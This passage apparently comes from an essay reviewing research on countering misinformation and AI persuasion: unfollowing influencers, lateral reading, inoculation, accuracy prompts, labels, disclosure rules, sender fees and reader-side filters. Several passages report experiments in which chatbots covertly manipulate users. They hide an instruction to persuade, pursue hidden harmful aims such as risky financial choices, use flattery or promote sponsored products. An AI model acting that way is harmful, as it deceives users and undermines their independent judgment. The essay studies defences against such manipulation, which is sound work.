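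Unfollowing an account takes a few seconds and keeps its later posts out of the reader's feed. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, that gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and liked their feeds better.

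People may not follow accurate sources without an incentive. In an experiment with 28,582 people, reported in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed adverts to X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The adverts encouraged them to follow accurate sources, but didn't change whom they followed.

What people stop seeing also matters. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut participants' exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% for several months. This had no measurable effect on participants' attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had seen the most content from these sources. The average user had seen little of it, so there was not much to remove. Hiding a prominent account may do more. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and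 colleagues (2026) report that hiding political leaders' posts on X made users less susceptible to misinformation.

A reader who can't ignore an unfamiliar website can look up what other sites say about it before reading it, which is called lateral reading. This can save time. Checking 37 claims from a chatbot at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, while finding out who runs the chatbot might take two minutes, and the answer would still be useful next time. But lateral reading gives more influence to whoever ranks search results or edits encyclopedia entries. It also offers little protection against a misleading headline in a reputable newspaper, such as the one in the *Chicago Tribune*.

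The best test of teaching the general public to check information is a randomised study of 2,666 German adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*. Some participants learned to check sources, and others learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling true from false, although some of the improvements could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, neither group was measurably different from the control group, which had also improved.

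Searching for a claim can also backfire by making false or misleading articles seem truer. In one experiment in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 1,054 people rated such articles, looked for evidence from another source, and rated them again. The German study found no such effect, perhaps because participants had learned how to search.

Motivation may be as important as skill. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* found that paying people for accurate judgments helped even when the material was technical. Nobody pays ordinary readers to check the news, and a busy reader may reasonably skip a check she knows how to make.

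### Inoculation

In inoculation, or prebunking, named after vaccination, people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with a warning and an explanation, before they encounter it in real content. One lesson about emotional language could apply to thousands of posts, so it should take much less attention than correcting each post.

Laboratory results for inoculation are fairly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique, but they became better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Recognising emotional language isn't enough, because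 an accurate report of a flood may be emotional too.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether inoculation changes what people share. In two preregistered field studies, they bought Twitter adverts aimed at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They aimed a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation at one group and a video about how children learn at the other. They found no meaningful effect on posting or retweeting. In the first study, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites.

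However, at most about 7.5% of the targeted users saw the video. Twitter sent the adverts to about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists, and about a quarter of those counted as viewers. Even if the video had halved the sharing of unreliable links among that 7.5%, the whole group's sharing would have fallen by less than 4%. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore don't regard the result as evidence that inoculation has no effect on sharing.

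They give other reasons to expect only small effects on sharing. Most people who share misinformation seem to do so out of partisanship or habit, so a lesson in spotting it may not stop them. Earlier research also found that this video's effect on recognising manipulation faded within 48 hours, although the effects of games and quizzes can last for days or weeks. Watching a 30-second video every two days would take about an hour and a half a year, which is reasonable for one technique, but covering ten would take 15 hours.

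### Prompts, labels and warnings

An accuracy prompt is a reminder to consider whether something is true. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports tests on 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. On Facebook, people who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after seeing a prompt. On Twitter, three prompts a day for more than a week reduced sharing of low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%.

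The effects of accuracy prompts are small, but each prompt takes only a moment to read. The prompts also don't require anyone to decide which posts are false, so they give their sender very little power over what other people see.

Verification labels help more but require more trust. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a panel that shows how many of a text's claims have support, such as "5/5", and lists the sources. They asked 81 people to rate short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

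| Label | Average rating of fabricated texts | Average rating of true texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without a label, people could not tell the true texts from the fabricated ones. The verification label produced a gap of more than four points between the two, but the topic may have contributed, because every fabricated text shown with the label was about matcha.

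The labels in this test were always right because the researchers set them by hand. Zhang and colleagues separately tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers. It searched the web for each claim and lowered the score if the model contradicted itself when asked the same question again. Given one accurate and one false answer, it would have scored the accurate one higher only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Popular misconceptions are a problem for such a system because many websites repeat them.

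The automatic version also gave government and university sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets ten times as much weight as Reddit. If the council published its incinerator documents on a government site, they would count for much more than a resident's post about the fumes. Whoever sets these weights can make a true but unwelcome claim look unsupported.

Another approach is to warn people about the persuader instead of assessing each claim. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers to inform people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a notice, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent AI label made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of participants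 already knew it was an AI.

A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot's effect on this group was 6.3 points, half its effect on people who saw no notice. Reading instructions on one card takes little attention, but the cards may protect people less as they get used to them. A dishonest campaign could also publish false instructions, so someone would have to audit them.

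A general warning avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the chatbots' effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

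Neither study shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the influence of misleading chatbots might do the same to accurate ones, such as those that talked people out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this risk. A propagandist could also exploit the effect by warning people that an honest rival is trying to manipulate them.

Some disclosures offer less protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book when a chatbot had instructions to promote such books with no limits on its methods. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce this kind of steering. Customers who know that a shop wants to sell a book may still believe what its chatbot tells them about the plot.

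### When more information makes things worse

Labels, fact checks and disclosures also take time to read. If a reader has ten minutes for 100 headlines, or six seconds each, a label that takes two seconds to read leaves four for the headline. The label helps if it is reliable enough to replace some of the reader's own checking, but otherwise it leaves less time to think.

A reader may save time by ignoring labels, particularly if most tell her nothing new. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* found that fact-check labels reduced belief in false claims but tags identifying state-run media did not, apparently because people rarely noticed the tags. Making every label larger would get more of them noticed, but each would then compete with the others for attention.

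In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) designed warnings about manipulative chatbots. Their first version had a panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic detected so far. The 12 people who tried it found the amount of information overwhelming and rarely used the panel. The researchers replaced it with an optional summary but kept the short tags that already appeared beneath manipulative messages.

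They then tested the new version on 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. The tags and summary reduced the chatbot's influence on beliefs by 78%. But the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text, its answers hardly agreed with those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

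Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, checked political headlines. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. At those rates, if 90 out of 100 headlines were true, it would correctly label 9 as false and wrongly label 18 as false, so a reader who trusted those labels would reject twice as many true headlines as false ones.

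In that experiment, the checks did not significantly improve people's discernment. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) more recently tested a live chatbot and had better results, perhaps because the chatbot could search the web and people could ask it questions. The chatbot's wrong verdicts still influenced what people believed.

A sender can also exploit a disclosure rule by disclosing too much. If the law made campaigns publish their chatbots' instructions, a campaign could hide the important sentence in 400 pages of text. A disclosure rule may therefore also need to limit how long the disclosure can be.

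### Making senders pay

Remedies aimed at senders address the imbalance Simon described between the effort of writing and the effort of reading, and they need not use the reader's attention. Zhang and colleagues draw on the theory of costly signals, in which a sign of quality is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Polished writing used to take education and effort, but AI has made it almost effortless to produce. Roozenbeek and colleagues mention a related proposal to make manipulation more expensive, for example by raising the cost of running networks of fake accounts.

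A simple way to deter mass submissions is to charge a fee for each one. If the Federal Communications Commission had charged one cent per comment, the 9.3 million comments against repeal under invented names would have cost $93,000, which would probably have deterred the student who submitted most of them. The broadband campaign's 8.5 million comments would have cost $85,000, but an industry can easily afford that. A fee high enough to stop the industry would also keep out many ordinary people, so fees work best against senders who have little money and need to send many messages.

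Identity checks can limit each person to one comment without charging for it. Asking for a name isn't enough, because senders can use other people's names, as the broadband campaign did. Requiring stricter proof, such as an official document, would stop more of this impersonation. But it would also create a record of who said what, which a government could use to punish critics, and some whistleblowers would stay silent.

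Rate limits depend on identity checks. A propagandist who wants to post 360 comments in one day on a local page that allows three per account needs 120 accounts. If accounts are free, the limit hardly slows him down, but if an identity check makes each fake account cost $5, he must spend $600. A limit per person also doesn't cap the total volume, as arXiv found.

Length caps protect readers from a single sender who provides large amounts of material. The closest test is an experiment in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. But a sender who has to cut material may cut whatever hurts their case. If the council had to reduce its 400 documents to ten pages, it could drop the two about the fumes. It would be safer to require a short summary that covers specified topics, such as emissions, and to keep all the documents searchable.

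The evidence that these measures reduce manipulation is mostly indirect. Researchers could test them in a field experiment by randomly assigning consultations to different rules, then comparing how many fake comments each received, how many real people gave up on commenting, and whether officials found the useful arguments. They should count the people who gave up separately, because a rule that deterred many real people would also leave officials with fewer comments to read.

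### Filters that work for the reader

A filter can save more attention than any label because people never have to look at what it removes. *It's the algorithm* reports a field experiment on a web search engine, with nearly half a million observations of people viewing results that included misinformation sites. Moving these sites down the rankings reduced engagement with them. Users had nothing extra to read, but the search engine's operator had to decide which sites to demote.

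An operator can use that power to show people fewer hostile political posts or more of them, and Piccardi and colleagues did both with different groups of X users. Their software also sent each user's feed to a remote server for scoring, so whoever ran such a service could see what its users were reading. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "there might be censorship concerns", although all the posts remained available further down the feed.

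*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people adjust their feeds with ordinary sentences, such as a request for more posts about a health programme. A log would list these instructions so that users could change them later. This would let people act on their considered preferences instead of their scrolling habits, and it would avoid the charge of paternalism because users would set the rules themselves.

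But Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that users who write their own filters often miss gaps and unusual cases. For example, a woman who asks for no news about a war might also miss a warning about her tap water. They developed an interview that helps users find such problems in advance, though it requires some attention when they set up the feed.

Software can also monitor a chatbot for manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool, separate from the chatbot, that looks for five kinds, including flattery and favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%.

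Making people also write a response to the warning worked no better than the warning alone, and it did not significantly reduce compliance. Briefing people about the techniques beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance either. Each group had only about 30 people, so moderate effects could have gone undetected. Overall, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so a tool that works only once users become suspicious would rarely help them.

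Filters help only the people who use them. In the study by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. *Attentional Harms and Digital Inequalities* points out that protective tools often require technical knowledge and sometimes money. People with less of either may remain vulnerable.

Researchers could test whether a filter helps its users by randomly giving it to some people and measuring whether they make better decisions, by their own standards, than people without it. For example, a shopper who wants the safest car seat should end up with a safer one, and ideally spend less time choosing it. The test should include accurate persuaders as well as misleading ones, because a filter that made people reject both would look successful if the study tested only manipulation.

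Researchers could also plant important facts in the material and count how many the filter misses. If it caught all 300 facts in 300 such tests, its true miss rate would probably be below 1%, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. Some of the planted facts should be harmful to the filter's owner or its advertisers, because a filter could catch other facts and still hide those. Researchers should compare how often it misses these harmful facts with how often it misses equally important facts about competitors.

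Few users could run such tests themselves, and experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people don't learn to distrust a bad assistant unless they find out when it was wrong. An independent organisation could test each filter once for everyone, and again whenever the owner changed it. Users would then have to check once whether they can trust that organisation, instead of checking every answer.
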